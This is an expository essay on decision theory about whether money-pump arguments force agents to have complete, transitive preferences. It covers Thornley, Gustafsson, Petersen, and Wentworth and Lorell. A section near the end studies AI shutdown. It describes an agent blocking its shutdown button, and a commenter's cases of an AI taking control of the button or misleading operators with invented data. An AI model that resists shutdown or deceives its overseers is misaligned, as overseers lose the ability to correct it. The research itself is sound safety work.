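Separability is the most disputed of these assumptions. If the agent knows at node 1 of the souring pump that it always breaks ties in favour of the album, swapping looks harmless. Gustafsson acknowledges this objection but replies that, by Separability, the agent could ignore its tie-breaking rule at node 2 without being irrational. He also rejects the suggestion that the agent should assume at node 2 that its first choice was rational. In his view, the loss of A is by then a sunk cost, and only the options still available should guide the agent.

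### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley replies with a policy that violates Separability. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down an option X never later chooses an option it ranks strictly below X. In the souring pump, an agent that has swapped A for B keeps B rather than trading it for A⁻, because A⁻ is worse than the A it gave up. The agent doesn't prefer A⁻ to B, so keeping B doesn't violate any of its preferences.

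Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can use backward induction. An agent uses backward induction when it predicts its later choices and takes them into account.

1. The agent goes on. Since it knew what lay ahead, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
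2. Suppose the policy now forces it to choose against a preference. Then the policy forbids one option, say Y, because X ≻ Y, and leaves only Z, although Y ≻ Z.
3. By transitivity, X ≻ Z.
4. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X, which contradicts line 1.

The result extends to any finite tree without chance events. If strict preference is transitive and there are finitely many outcomes, there is at least one outcome M such that the agent prefers no other outcome to M. The agent can head for M from the start. At every later node, the policy allows M because nothing the agent has turned down is better. Choosing M also doesn't go against a preference, because nothing still available is better.

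The same policy defeats Gustafsson's longer pump. An agent that has declined B at node 3 will not take B⁻ at node 4, so it keeps A. It also will not take A⁻⁻ at node 2 after declining A⁻ at node 1. The agent can predict this at node 1, so it knows that declining A⁻ leads to A or B, without the risk that previously made it pay.

If the agent doesn't know in advance which trades it will be offered, the policy still never requires it to take Z when it prefers an available Y, because anything that rules out Y also rules out Z. But the policy may leave the agent with no permitted option. For example, the agent might swap A for B, and the trader might then withdraw B and offer a choice between A⁻ and A⁻⁻. An agent with complete preferences can suffer the same bad luck. Thornley has since said, in a discussion of pumps against intransitive preferences, that he has become less convinced that it's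 reasonable to assume advance knowledge of the trades when predicting what advanced AI will do.

Gustafsson would say that the agent is letting a sunk cost influence its choice. But people usually object to sunk-cost reasoning because it leads someone to pass up a better option on account of what they have already spent. Thornley's agent never does this, because its history matters only when its current preferences leave the choice open. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) takes a related view of human behaviour. It argues that completeness is neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible, and it uses an analysis of rational choice with incomplete preferences to explain several supposed anomalies, including the sunk cost effect.

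The idea of consulting one's past choices is older than the dispute about AI. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), the economist Mandler distinguished what an agent chooses from what it judges to be better for it. An agent that keeps what it has whenever it cannot compare two options may make choices that look intransitive, yet never trade its way down to something worse. In *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013), the philosophers Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences might escape money pumps by making plans and sticking to them, or by considering its past decisions. They cited Mandler for the second approach.

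Thornley's proof doesn't refute Gustafsson's claim about rationality, because Gustafsson can reply that the policy is irrational. But for the forecast that advanced AI will have complete preferences, it matters only whether a capable agent could follow the policy, and nothing in the agent's preferences prevents it from doing so. Anyone who makes that forecast therefore needs a reason to think that advanced AI won't follow the policy.

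### The sweetening pump and three choice rules

An agent can pursue a dominated strategy without losing anything it had. Let A⁺ be the egg with two dollars, and suppose the agent also has a gap between A⁺ and the album. It again starts with A and can swap it for B, but this time it can then swap B for A⁺. If it keeps A, it loses nothing but does worse than it could have, because two swaps would have given it the egg and an extra dollar.

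John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, suggested a rule under which an agent trades only when it strictly prefers what it is offered to what it has. The rule protects the agent from the souring pump, because the agent never swaps the egg for the album. For the same reason, the agent never reaches A⁺ in the sweetening pump. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that agents with gaps in their preferences play dominated strategies. Thornley replied that they had considered only this rule.

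He proposed another, the Caprice Rule, which describes the agent by several utility functions at once. For example, one might rank the egg above the album and another the album above the egg, with an extra dollar raising utility on both. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

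| Choice rule | Possible results in the souring pump | Possible results in the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| At each step, take any option unless another on offer is strictly preferred to it | A, B or A⁻ (A⁻ is dominated) | A, B or A⁺ (A is dominated) |
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | A | A (dominated) |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A⁺ |

The Caprice Rule implies Thornley's earlier policy but is stronger. An agent that keeps A at the first step of the sweetening pump hasn't previously turned down A⁺, so the earlier policy, read literally, permits this choice. The Caprice Rule forbids it because it compares whole sequences of choices.

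To do so, the agent must know that the album can lead to A⁺. If it doesn't, it may keep A and later discover that it missed a dollar. But an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between A and B can make the same mistake, so the mistake is caused by ignorance, not by incomplete preferences.

### The holiday puzzle

In the souring pump, a cautious agent can avoid trouble by never swapping. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which no first choice is safe. On Monday you face two boxes, one with tickets for a safari and the other with tickets for a scuba diving holiday, and you must put $50 in one of them. On Tuesday you take one box. You don't prefer either holiday to the other, even when one comes with an extra $50.

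Suppose you put the $50 in the box with the safari tickets. On Tuesday you can have the safari with $50 or the diving without it, and you have no preference between them. If you take the diving, you end up with $50 less than you could have had, because you could have put the money in the diving box. If you put it there instead, the same problem arises when you take the safari. Gustafsson describes a money pump with this structure, which he also considers a poor way to make money.

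Seamus Bradley describes the puzzle as a conflict between three claims:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- An option is permissible whenever nothing available is strictly preferred to it.
- Taking the box without the money on Tuesday is impermissible.

Hedden seems to favour giving up the last claim, and Adam Elga gives up the first. Bradley gives up the claim about permissibility. He accepts that an agent must not choose an option if they prefer another available one. But if the agent prefers no alternative to an option and cannot rank it against at least one of them, he thinks preferences alone don't settle whether the agent may choose it.

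Elga's objection to any solution that relies on plans is close to Gustafsson's principle of Separability. If somebody offered you the safari with $50 or the diving without the $50, you could rationally take either. Elga finds it odd that your earlier dealings with the boxes should change what is rational when your present preferences are the same in both cases.

Bradley answers by distinguishing choosing, which you do for a reason, from picking, which you do when reasons have run out, as when you take one of several identical cans of soup. He accepts that only present preferences matter to choosing, but he thinks some ways of picking between options you cannot compare are more rational than others. By putting the money in the safari box, you commit yourself to picking in a way that fits that decision, even if you have not made a plan. Bradley compares this to asserting something, which commits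 you to its logical consequences even if you have not thought of them.

Bradley defends this way of picking on the grounds that an agent that follows it never ends up with something it considers worse than what it could have had, unless its preferences change or were irrational to begin with. He argues for this informally in simple cases and leaves a general proof for later work. He also leaves open how wrong it would be to break the commitment. That is a weakness if the aim is to say what rationality requires on Tuesday, but the rule's benefit to the agent may be enough for predicting how a well-designed machine would behave. Thornley's policy leads to the same choice as Bradley's commitment. You turned down the diving with $50 when you put the money in the safari box, so you don't now take the diving without it.

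### Petersen's invulnerability results

Sami Petersen proved more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which covers trees with chance events as well as choices. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it, opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain in a non-forcing pump, and invulnerable if it is both.

Thornley's proof assumes that preferences are transitive, but these results assume only a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. Under this condition, if an agent likes X₁ at least as much as X₂, X₂ at least as much as X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, it must not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. It may still have a gap between X₁ and Xₙ, which transitivity would forbid.

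The choice rule builds on Strong Maximality, from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until no more can be removed. Suppose it prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, but has a preferential gap between X and Z. If it only avoided options worse than another available option, it could choose X or Z. Strong Maximality also eliminates Z, leaving only X. If preferences are transitive, the extra elimination makes no difference. Bradley showed that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent.

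Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans and adds a condition about the past. A plan is permissible at a node if it passes Strong Maximality among the plans still available, and no other plan that passes was more choiceworthy earlier in the tree. In the souring pump, the added condition excludes A⁻ at node 2 because keeping A was better at the start. This condition only breaks ties among plans that pass the test of present preferences, so it never makes the agent choose against those preferences.

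Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan, so Petersen considers several approaches. A myopic agent treats every choice as its last. A naive agent picks the best available plan at each node, without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by backward induction. When it might take any of several options at a later node, it considers each possibility in turn and compares the results, a procedure called splitting.

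- **Proposition 1.** Under certainty, a myopic agent with Suzumura consistent preferences that uses Strong Maximality is unexploitable.
- **Proposition 2.** Under certainty, a naive agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality is consistent over time. Any plan it finds acceptable now remains acceptable as it carries the plan out, and anything it finds acceptable later was acceptable from the start. It therefore never ends up with a dominated outcome.
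- **Proposition 3.** The same consistency holds for a naive agent under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- **Proposition 4.** A sophisticated agent that uses plain Strong Maximality, even with splitting, may fail to be opportunistic.
- **Proposition 5.** Under certainty, replacing plain Strong Maximality with Dynamic Strong Maximality removes this failure.
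- **Proposition 6.** A sophisticated agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality is also consistent over time under uncertainty, without the condition on probabilities in Proposition 3.

Proposition 1 holds because, if a pump forces every step, each new holding must rank above the last in a chain of preferences. Ending up with something worse than the first holding would turn the chain into a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's four-node pump, because his agent is not myopic. A myopic agent would refuse to swap A for A⁻ at node 1, but his agent accepts the swap because it looks ahead and wants to avoid choices it might otherwise make later.

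The condition in Proposition 3 fails in some unusual cases. Suppose a reliable predictor decides what to put in a transparent box according to what it expects the agent to do after seeing the contents. The agent's plan for what to do after seeing certain contents then affects how likely those contents are. Naive choice can go wrong in such cases even for agents with complete preferences, so incomplete preferences aren't the reason for the restriction. Propositions 3 and 6 also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the tree, and that the agent values a plan for a chance event by averaging over the event's possible results.

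The condition about the past is needed because of Proposition 4. An option that is acceptable in a small set may be unacceptable in a larger one. For example, an agent with a gap may take either A⁻ or B when those are the only options. If A is also available, the agent may still take B but not A⁻. Backward induction can miss this because it compares only the options at each node.

Under a third approach, resolute choice, the agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out whatever it later prefers. Petersen gives no separate proofs for this approach, since such an agent avoids dominated plans by construction.

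Together, the results show that, contrary to the claim about coherence theorems, some agents with no expected utility representation never pursue a dominated strategy when they know the decision tree. Wentworth had suspected that the counterexamples relied on small trees and would matter less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen replied that the proofs assume nothing about the tree's size or complexity.

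Another commenter accepted the propositions but thought they had little bearing on what people would build. This commenter argued that anyone who can build an agent with incomplete preferences that follows Petersen's rule can build an equally powerful agent with complete preferences at least as easily, and that the second agent needs no special rule to avoid dominated strategies. Theorems about invulnerability can't settle this objection, because it concerns which design is simpler. Wentworth separately objected that an agent that settles on one plan and sticks to it may afterwards behave just as if its preferences had been complete.

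## Do agents with incomplete preferences end up acting as if their preferences were complete?

Petersen's results show that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without giving up its preferential gaps, but they don't show that the agent will keep those gaps. It might do better by committing in advance to fill them, or its choices might fill them one at a time until nobody could distinguish it from an agent with complete preferences. In either case, the forecast about advanced AI could be roughly right even though no coherence theorem supports it.

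John Wentworth once thought that gaps in an agent's preferences did no harm. In *Why Subagents?* he described an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom pizza when it has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when it has mushroom. It never trades one for the other, and he argued that it is not necessarily exploitable. He proposed modelling such an agent as a group of utility maximizers, or subagents. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, later persuaded him that he had overlooked the contracts these subagents could make with each other. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, sets out the revised argument.

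### A committee that can sign contracts

In their model, an agent is a committee that prefers one option to another only if every member does. Any member can therefore veto a trade, and the agent has a preferential gap where members disagree. Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who must share a pizza.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
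| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

A few times, someone offers John and David a randomly chosen pizza in exchange for the one they have. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John therefore vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. Together, the two trades would have taken them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

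Before trading starts, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto on one of these swaps. But this may leave one of them worse off. For example, suppose they start with anchovy three times out of four and with mushroom otherwise, and get a single offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses anchovy too often. They can fix this by randomizing, so that David gives up his veto only with probability 1/3.

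| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1.375 | 2.625 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his, David with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

Under the randomized contract, anchovy is as likely as before, and all the probability of mushroom has moved to pepperoni. Both members gain.

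Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any finite set of options:

1. Find options X, Y and Z such that the agent prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. In the example, these are mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy.
2. Let r be the probability of adding a preference for Z over X, and s the probability of adding a preference for Y over Z. Raising r makes the agent end up with Z more often, and raising s makes it end up with Z less often.
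3. Set both to 1 and check how often the agent now ends up with Z. If it does so more often than before, lower r until the frequency is back to its original value. If it does so less often, lower s instead. Some value will work because the frequency changes continuously.
4. Draw the random numbers once, before any trading, and adopt the resulting preferences.
5. Repeat until no such X, Y and Z remain.

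The options then fall into groups. The agent has no preference between options in the same group, and if it prefers one option to an option in another group, it prefers every option in the first group to every option in the second. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximizer's preferences are stable, since any other agent has an incentive to sign another contract.

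They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. The argument assumes that the members agree on how likely each offer is, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they planned ahead while trading, they would value a pizza partly for what they could later exchange it for. That value changes as time runs out or news arrives, so the contract would have to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking. The argument also weakens if some trades have no chance of happening, for example because they would reverse a death. Wentworth accepted that the committee might then gain nothing from a contract and be indifferent to it.

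The resulting utility function ranks toppings but not gambles over toppings, which expected utility theory also requires. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that if the committee's preferences over gambles have an expected utility representation, and the committee is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Here, the order pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom results if David's weight is between half and twice John's. But the theorem assumes the expected utility representation, so it can't show that contracts would produce one.

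### Foresight and opposite pumps

Thornley's main reply was that the committee gains from a contract only because it trades without looking ahead. The committee faces a sweetening pump, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A⁺. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows which trades are coming will make at least the first swap, so it ends up with anchovy or pepperoni and never with mushroom. A contract therefore has no probability of mushroom to shift to pepperoni. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns that it missed pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

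The remaining possibility is that something farsighted sets a shortsighted agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer, evolution and training as candidates. Thornley considered this a good result but not a defence of the original claim, which was that the agent itself notices that only expected utility maximization avoids dominated strategies. He added that human designers might want the gaps in the agent's preferences and could try to keep them.

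He also argued that even a farsighted designer may gain nothing from filling a gap. Suppose the agent will face one of two equally likely pumps. In the first, choosing A ends the trading, while choosing B leads to an offer of A⁺. In the second, choosing B ends the trading, while choosing A leads to an offer of B⁺, a slightly better version of B. The agent sees only the first choice and takes A with probability p. It pursues a dominated strategy if it takes A in the first pump or B in the second, which has probability

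0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

for every p. Committing the agent to A or to B therefore makes no difference. If the first pump has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, committing it to B reduces the risk to 0.4, but only foresight can reduce it further.

This calculation assumes that p is the same in both pumps, which is true for an agent that picks at random, but a committee with vetoes keeps whatever it has. If it starts with A in the first pump and B in the second, it pursues a dominated strategy every time. Ranking A⁺ above B, and B above A, would get it A⁺ in the first pump and halve its risk of pursuing a dominated strategy. The counterexample shows that completing preferences doesn't always help, but it doesn't show that a committee of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe never benefits.

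Thornley pointed out that commitments can also help shortsighted agents whose preferences are complete. For example, a designer might commit an agent to accepting a mushroom pizza, even though it likes mushroom less than what it has, because many people will then trade it a sausage pizza for the mushroom one. He took the essay to show mainly that commitments help shortsighted agents, whether or not their preferences are complete.

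### When the agent doesn't know which trades will come

Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. For example, when John and David consider swapping mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. He also noted that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and filling them.

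Thornley extended the Caprice Rule to cover this uncertainty. Suppose an agent that swaps A for B has a 50% chance of later being offered A⁺, which it would accept with probability q. Swapping then amounts to a lottery that gives A⁺ with probability 0.5q and B otherwise. If the agent prefers one of A and the lottery to the other, it chooses the one it prefers. If it has a gap between them, Thornley says that neither choice is dominated. The same method works for larger decision trees, since the agent can predict its choice at each later point and work backwards.

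One commenter objected to the case in which the agent keeps A. If the agent had swapped A for B and planned to accept any offer of A⁺, it would have got A⁺ half the time and B the other half. The commenter thought this made keeping A a dominated strategy, since A⁺ is better than A and B is not worse.

Thornley replied that this standard leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides between two states, and consider four options:

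- B for certain.
- B⁻ on heads and A⁺ on tails.
- A for certain.
- A⁻ on heads and B⁺ on tails.

Each option is better than the next in one state and incomparable with it in the other. The last option has the same advantage over the first, because B⁺ is better than B and A⁻ is incomparable with B. An agent that followed the commenter's standard would therefore prefer each option to the next and the last to the first. This cycle is a strong reason to reject the standard, at least for anyone who wants to use money pumps to argue for orderly preferences.

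A weaker principle avoids the cycle. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses opaque sweetening. For example, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the Fabergé egg and which holds the wedding album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. However the coin lands, the agent has a preferential gap between the two boxes' contents. But both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album, and the first also contains a dollar. The paper argues that the agent must prefer the first box. This principle doesn't require the agent to give up A for an even chance of A⁺ or B, because that lottery offers only a 50% chance of something at least as good as A. An agent can therefore satisfy the principle and keep its gap.

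### Trammelling

An agent that signs no contract might still lose the gaps in its preferences through its own choices. In the souring pump, an agent that has swapped A for B must refuse A⁻, even though it has no preference between B and A⁻. A commenter suggested that, through such refusals, the Caprice Rule gradually completes an agent's preferences. Thornley agreed that this could happen once the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

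*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls the problem trammelling, which Petersen defines as repeated choices shrinking the set of options an agent's rule permits. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face, or at least has probabilities for them. Such an agent picks one of several permissible plans at the start and carries it out. They compare it to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. They acknowledge that this is a conceptual argument and not a theorem.

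The formal results cover trees without chance events, in which an agent reaches what it thought was the end and finds more choices there.

- **Proposition 7.** If the additional choices bring no new options, the agent's choice remains arbitrary, so no gaps are filled.
- **Proposition 8.** If preferences are transitive, the choice remains arbitrary among available options that are mutually incomparable, provided that the agent strictly prefers no option to any of them.
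- **Proposition 9.** Suppose preferences are transitive and the options divide into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. Then the number of options among which its choice remains arbitrary is at least the number of classes.

For example, suppose an agent can't rank a safari, a diving holiday and a cruise, each of which comes with $0, $10 or $20. These options form three classes, and the agent's choice among the three holidays with $20 remains arbitrary. But trammelling can affect choices involving the other options. Suppose the agent turns down the safari with $20 for the diving holiday with $20, and is then unexpectedly offered the safari with $10 in exchange. It must refuse, even though it has no preference between the diving holiday with $20 and the safari with $10, because it knows it could have had the safari with $20.

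Proposition 9 therefore limits trammelling only loosely. With two classes, it guarantees an arbitrary choice between only two options, even if thousands are available. It also doesn't apply to the pizza committee, which can compare anchovy with sausage and sausage with mushroom, but not anchovy with mushroom, so its options don't divide into such classes. Petersen leaves the combination of unexpected choices and chance events for later work.

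### Can an observer tell a remembered choice from a preference?

Wentworth objected that the agent's behaviour matters, not which plans it was once permitted to choose. He argued that if the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, Petersen's proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling".

Petersen answered that assuming complete preferences would give wrong predictions in other situations. Suppose an agent with a gap may take either A⁺ or B when choosing from A, A⁺ and B. An observer who attributes this to indifference will wrongly predict that the agent always takes B⁺ when choosing from A⁺, B and B⁺.

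This reply works if the observer can see what the agent does in many separate situations. Complete preferences can always explain a single sequence of actions. Thornley described an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B⁺. A commenter pointed out that an agent that likes A best could do the same, since it doesn't have to take the shortest route to A. If people can run and test an AI system many times, comparing its behavior across situations is more informative. But an agent that has already made many choices, and remembers them, may have few arbitrary choices left.

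The answer also depends on what "preference" means. If preferring X to Y just means reliably choosing X over Y, an agent that refuses A⁻ because it earlier turned down A prefers B to A⁻. Thornley suggested a stricter definition, under which the agent must also take opportunities to shift probability from Y to X. An agent that keeps B only because it remembers turning down A might not shift probability from A⁻ to B. A commenter asked whether such an agent would be vulnerable to a money pump whose second step offers two mixtures of B and A⁻.

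Even a careful observer may find it hard to identify incomplete preferences. Mauricio Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, found that if the observer can't choose the sets of options the agent faces, it is computationally hard to test whether the agent's choices maximize some preference that may be incomplete. Slightly improving one option to see whether the agent then prefers it reveals a gap in the agent's preferences only if the agent is rational in certain ways. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derived the exact conditions for such arguments.

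### Why the gaps matter for shutdown

Thornley wants to make AI systems safer by using preferential gaps to build agents that do useful work but don't try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. As Wentworth described it, such an agent should spend resources to get a better outcome if people press the shutdown button, and to get a better outcome if they don't, but it should spend nothing to influence whether they press it. This is the same pattern as in the example of the egg and the album, and an agent with complete preferences can't have it in general.

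*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a principle called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, under which an agent has a preference between two possible histories only if they have the same length. Such an agent has no preference about how long it runs.

Gaps in an agent's preferences don't determine what it does when shutdown is uncertain, since it might arbitrarily choose to block the button. Thornley therefore adds a principle called Timestep Dominance. The agent must prefer one action to another if the first gives at least as much expected utility for every possible time of shutdown, and more for at least one. In his example, blocking the button lowers utility by one unit at the first step but makes a later shutdown more likely.

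| Action | Utility if shutdown comes at step 2 | Utility if shutdown comes at step 3 | Overall expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized its overall expected utility would block the button, but an agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance would leave it alone, because doing so gets it one unit more whichever time shutdown occurs. Thornley argues that trammelling would not change this, since it turns preferential gaps into preferences but doesn't reverse preferences the agent already has.

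The argument assumes that resisting shutdown always uses up resources that the agent could otherwise have used before it shuts down. A commenter gave several cases in which resisting might not use up any. For example, an AI could use idle computing time to take control of the button, or mislead its operators because inventing data takes less effort than gathering it. Leaving the button alone would then no longer be better at every possible shutdown time, so Timestep Dominance would not require it.

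Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce the basic pattern. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares). The agents collected coins and could press buttons that made the game last longer. The reward encouraged them to collect as many coins as possible for whatever length they chose, and to choose each possible length equally often. They learned to do both almost optimally, but they still sometimes pressed the buttons that extended the game. Applying this result to shutdown also requires that an agent that chooses lengths at random won't give anything up to influence them, which Thornley presents as a hypothesis.

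*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a different solution, in which the value of shutting down depends on the user's instructions. The solution uses utilities in which some differences are infinitely larger than others, so it gives up the continuity axiom.

Thornley's proposal also works only if the agent keeps its gaps, and he concedes that it may have no reason to. An agent usually resists changes to its preferences because they would lead it to choices it now considers worse. But filling a gap between X and Y only leads it to choose one of them reliably, and it considers neither worse than the other. Thornley calls this a serious limitation and suggests training agents to value their current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that. An agent that is indifferent to filling a gap might do so under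 one of Wentworth and Lorell's contracts for a very small benefit.

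## Do money pumps force preferences to satisfy transitivity and independence?

An agent with no preferential gaps can still lack an expected utility representation, because its preferences may be cyclic or violate independence. A coherence theorem would have to show that such an agent loses too. Money pumps are more effective against these preferences than against gaps. A trader can exploit cyclic preferences, and some violations of independence, even when the agent foresees every offer, if the agent decides at each step by looking only at what lies ahead. But an agent that makes a plan at the start and keeps to it pays nothing.

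### Pumps that work despite foresight

Suppose again that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A, and a trader will offer it C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ (A minus a penny) for B. The agent still prefers A⁻ to B. An agent that reasons backwards accepts C and then stops. In *Money pump with foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2000) showed that the trader can prevent this by repeating any offer the agent refuses, while still making three offers in total.

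1. At the third offer, the agent accepts whatever comes, because it always prefers the thing on offer to the thing it holds.
2. If it accepted C at the start, the second offer is B. Accepting leads to A⁻, and refusing leads to the same offer again and so to B. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts.
3. If it refused C at the start, the second offer is C again. Accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C. It prefers B to C, so it accepts and ends with B.
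4. The first offer is therefore a choice between ending with A⁻ and ending with B. The agent accepts, makes all three trades, and has paid a penny for what it already had.

This reasoning has the weakness that Gustafsson avoided in his argument for completeness. Line 3 assumes that the agent would choose well after refusing the first offer, even though refusing it is a mistake by the argument's conclusion.

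*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes the weakness by reversing the offers and ending the trade as soon as the agent accepts one.

- Node 1: swap A for A⁻, which means giving away a penny.
- Node 2: swap A for B.
- Node 3: swap A for C.

At node 3 the agent would take C. Refusing B at node 2 would lead to C, so it would take B. Refusing A⁻ at node 1 would lead to B, and the agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays the penny. It could have kept A by refusing all three offers. Because accepting any offer ends the trading, the argument by contradiction that Gustafsson used for his four-node pump against gaps also works here, and it requires no assumptions about how the agent behaves after a mistake. If the preferences remain cyclic despite differences of a cent, the trader can add rounds at the start until the agent pays more than a million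 dollars at the first offer.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed that an agent can escape the pump by avoiding, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from everything available at the start. It might have picked A, B or C, but not A⁻, because it prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only option to which it prefers A⁻. The agent therefore refuses to pay at node 1. Gustafsson answers that the agent still chooses irrationally. He dismisses as irrelevant Ahmed's reply that it keeps its money, but that reply is very relevant to a forecast about machines.

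But Gustafsson also has a pump that defeats Ahmed's rule. The agent holds a ticket that will turn into A, B or C with equal probability. The trader offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses, the trader waits for the result and then offers, for two pennies, to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B. The agent would accept any of these swaps, so refusing leaves it with the same odds of A, B and C but two pennies less, which is worse than paying one penny now. Whether it pays or refuses, the agent ends up with something it would not have picked at the start, so Ahmed's rule doesn't rule out paying.

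### From acyclicity to transitivity

These pumps establish acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity. Suppose you like your coffee sweet and care only about its taste. You can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, but you can taste the difference that two lumps make. You are then indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but you prefer three to one. This violates transitivity without any cycle of strict preferences, and the trader can't rely on you to accept the swaps required to pump you.

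Gustafsson turns the ties into preferences by adding small charges. If one lump is free, two cost a cent and three cost two cents, you prefer one lump to two because they taste the same to you and one lump is cheaper. You prefer two to three for the same reason. If the sweeter taste is worth more than two cents to you, you also prefer three to one, which completes a cycle that the trader can exploit.

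The step from "tastes the same and costs a cent more" to "worse" is itself an instance of transitivity. It requires that if you are indifferent between X and Y, and prefer Y to a slightly worse Y⁻, then you prefer X to Y⁻. Someone who rejects transitivity may reject this too. They might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference is as insensitive to small costs as a preferential gap, so his four-node pump works against it. His case for transitivity then depends on an argument that Thornley's history-dependent policy blocks.

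He has another argument that uses bets. Suppose exactly one of three states will occur, each has some chance of occurring, and the number of lumps in your coffee depends on which one does.

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first bet is better than the second in state 1, the second is better than the third in state 3, and the third is better than the first in state 2. Each pair is equally good in the other states. If you prefer a bet that is better in one state and at least as good in the others, your preferences among the three bets form a cycle. This avoids the Austin problem, but Gustafsson acknowledges that the principle may seem to assume part of independence, and he later uses transitivity to argue for independence.

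Neither route rules out an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. Gustafsson needs completeness to exclude this agent. Without completeness, his money pumps still support Suzumura consistency, but Petersen's invulnerable agents already satisfy that condition.

### A decision tree for independence

The standard counterexamples to independence involve risk. Suppose an agent prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Many people find both preferences natural. When one option is certain, it seems foolish to risk getting nothing, but when both options will probably pay nothing, the larger prize looks more attractive.

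The second pair of lotteries is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Independence therefore requires the agent to rank both pairs the same way.

Both pairs fit into one decision tree. The agent holds a ticket and will spin a wheel with a 25% chance of winning. If the agent loses, the ticket pays nothing. If the agent wins, the ticket becomes an 80% chance of $4,000. A trader makes up to two offers, and the agent knows both in advance.

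- Node 1, before the spin: pay the trader $10 to go away.
- Node 2, after a win, if the agent refused to pay: swap the 80% chance of $4,000 for $3,000.

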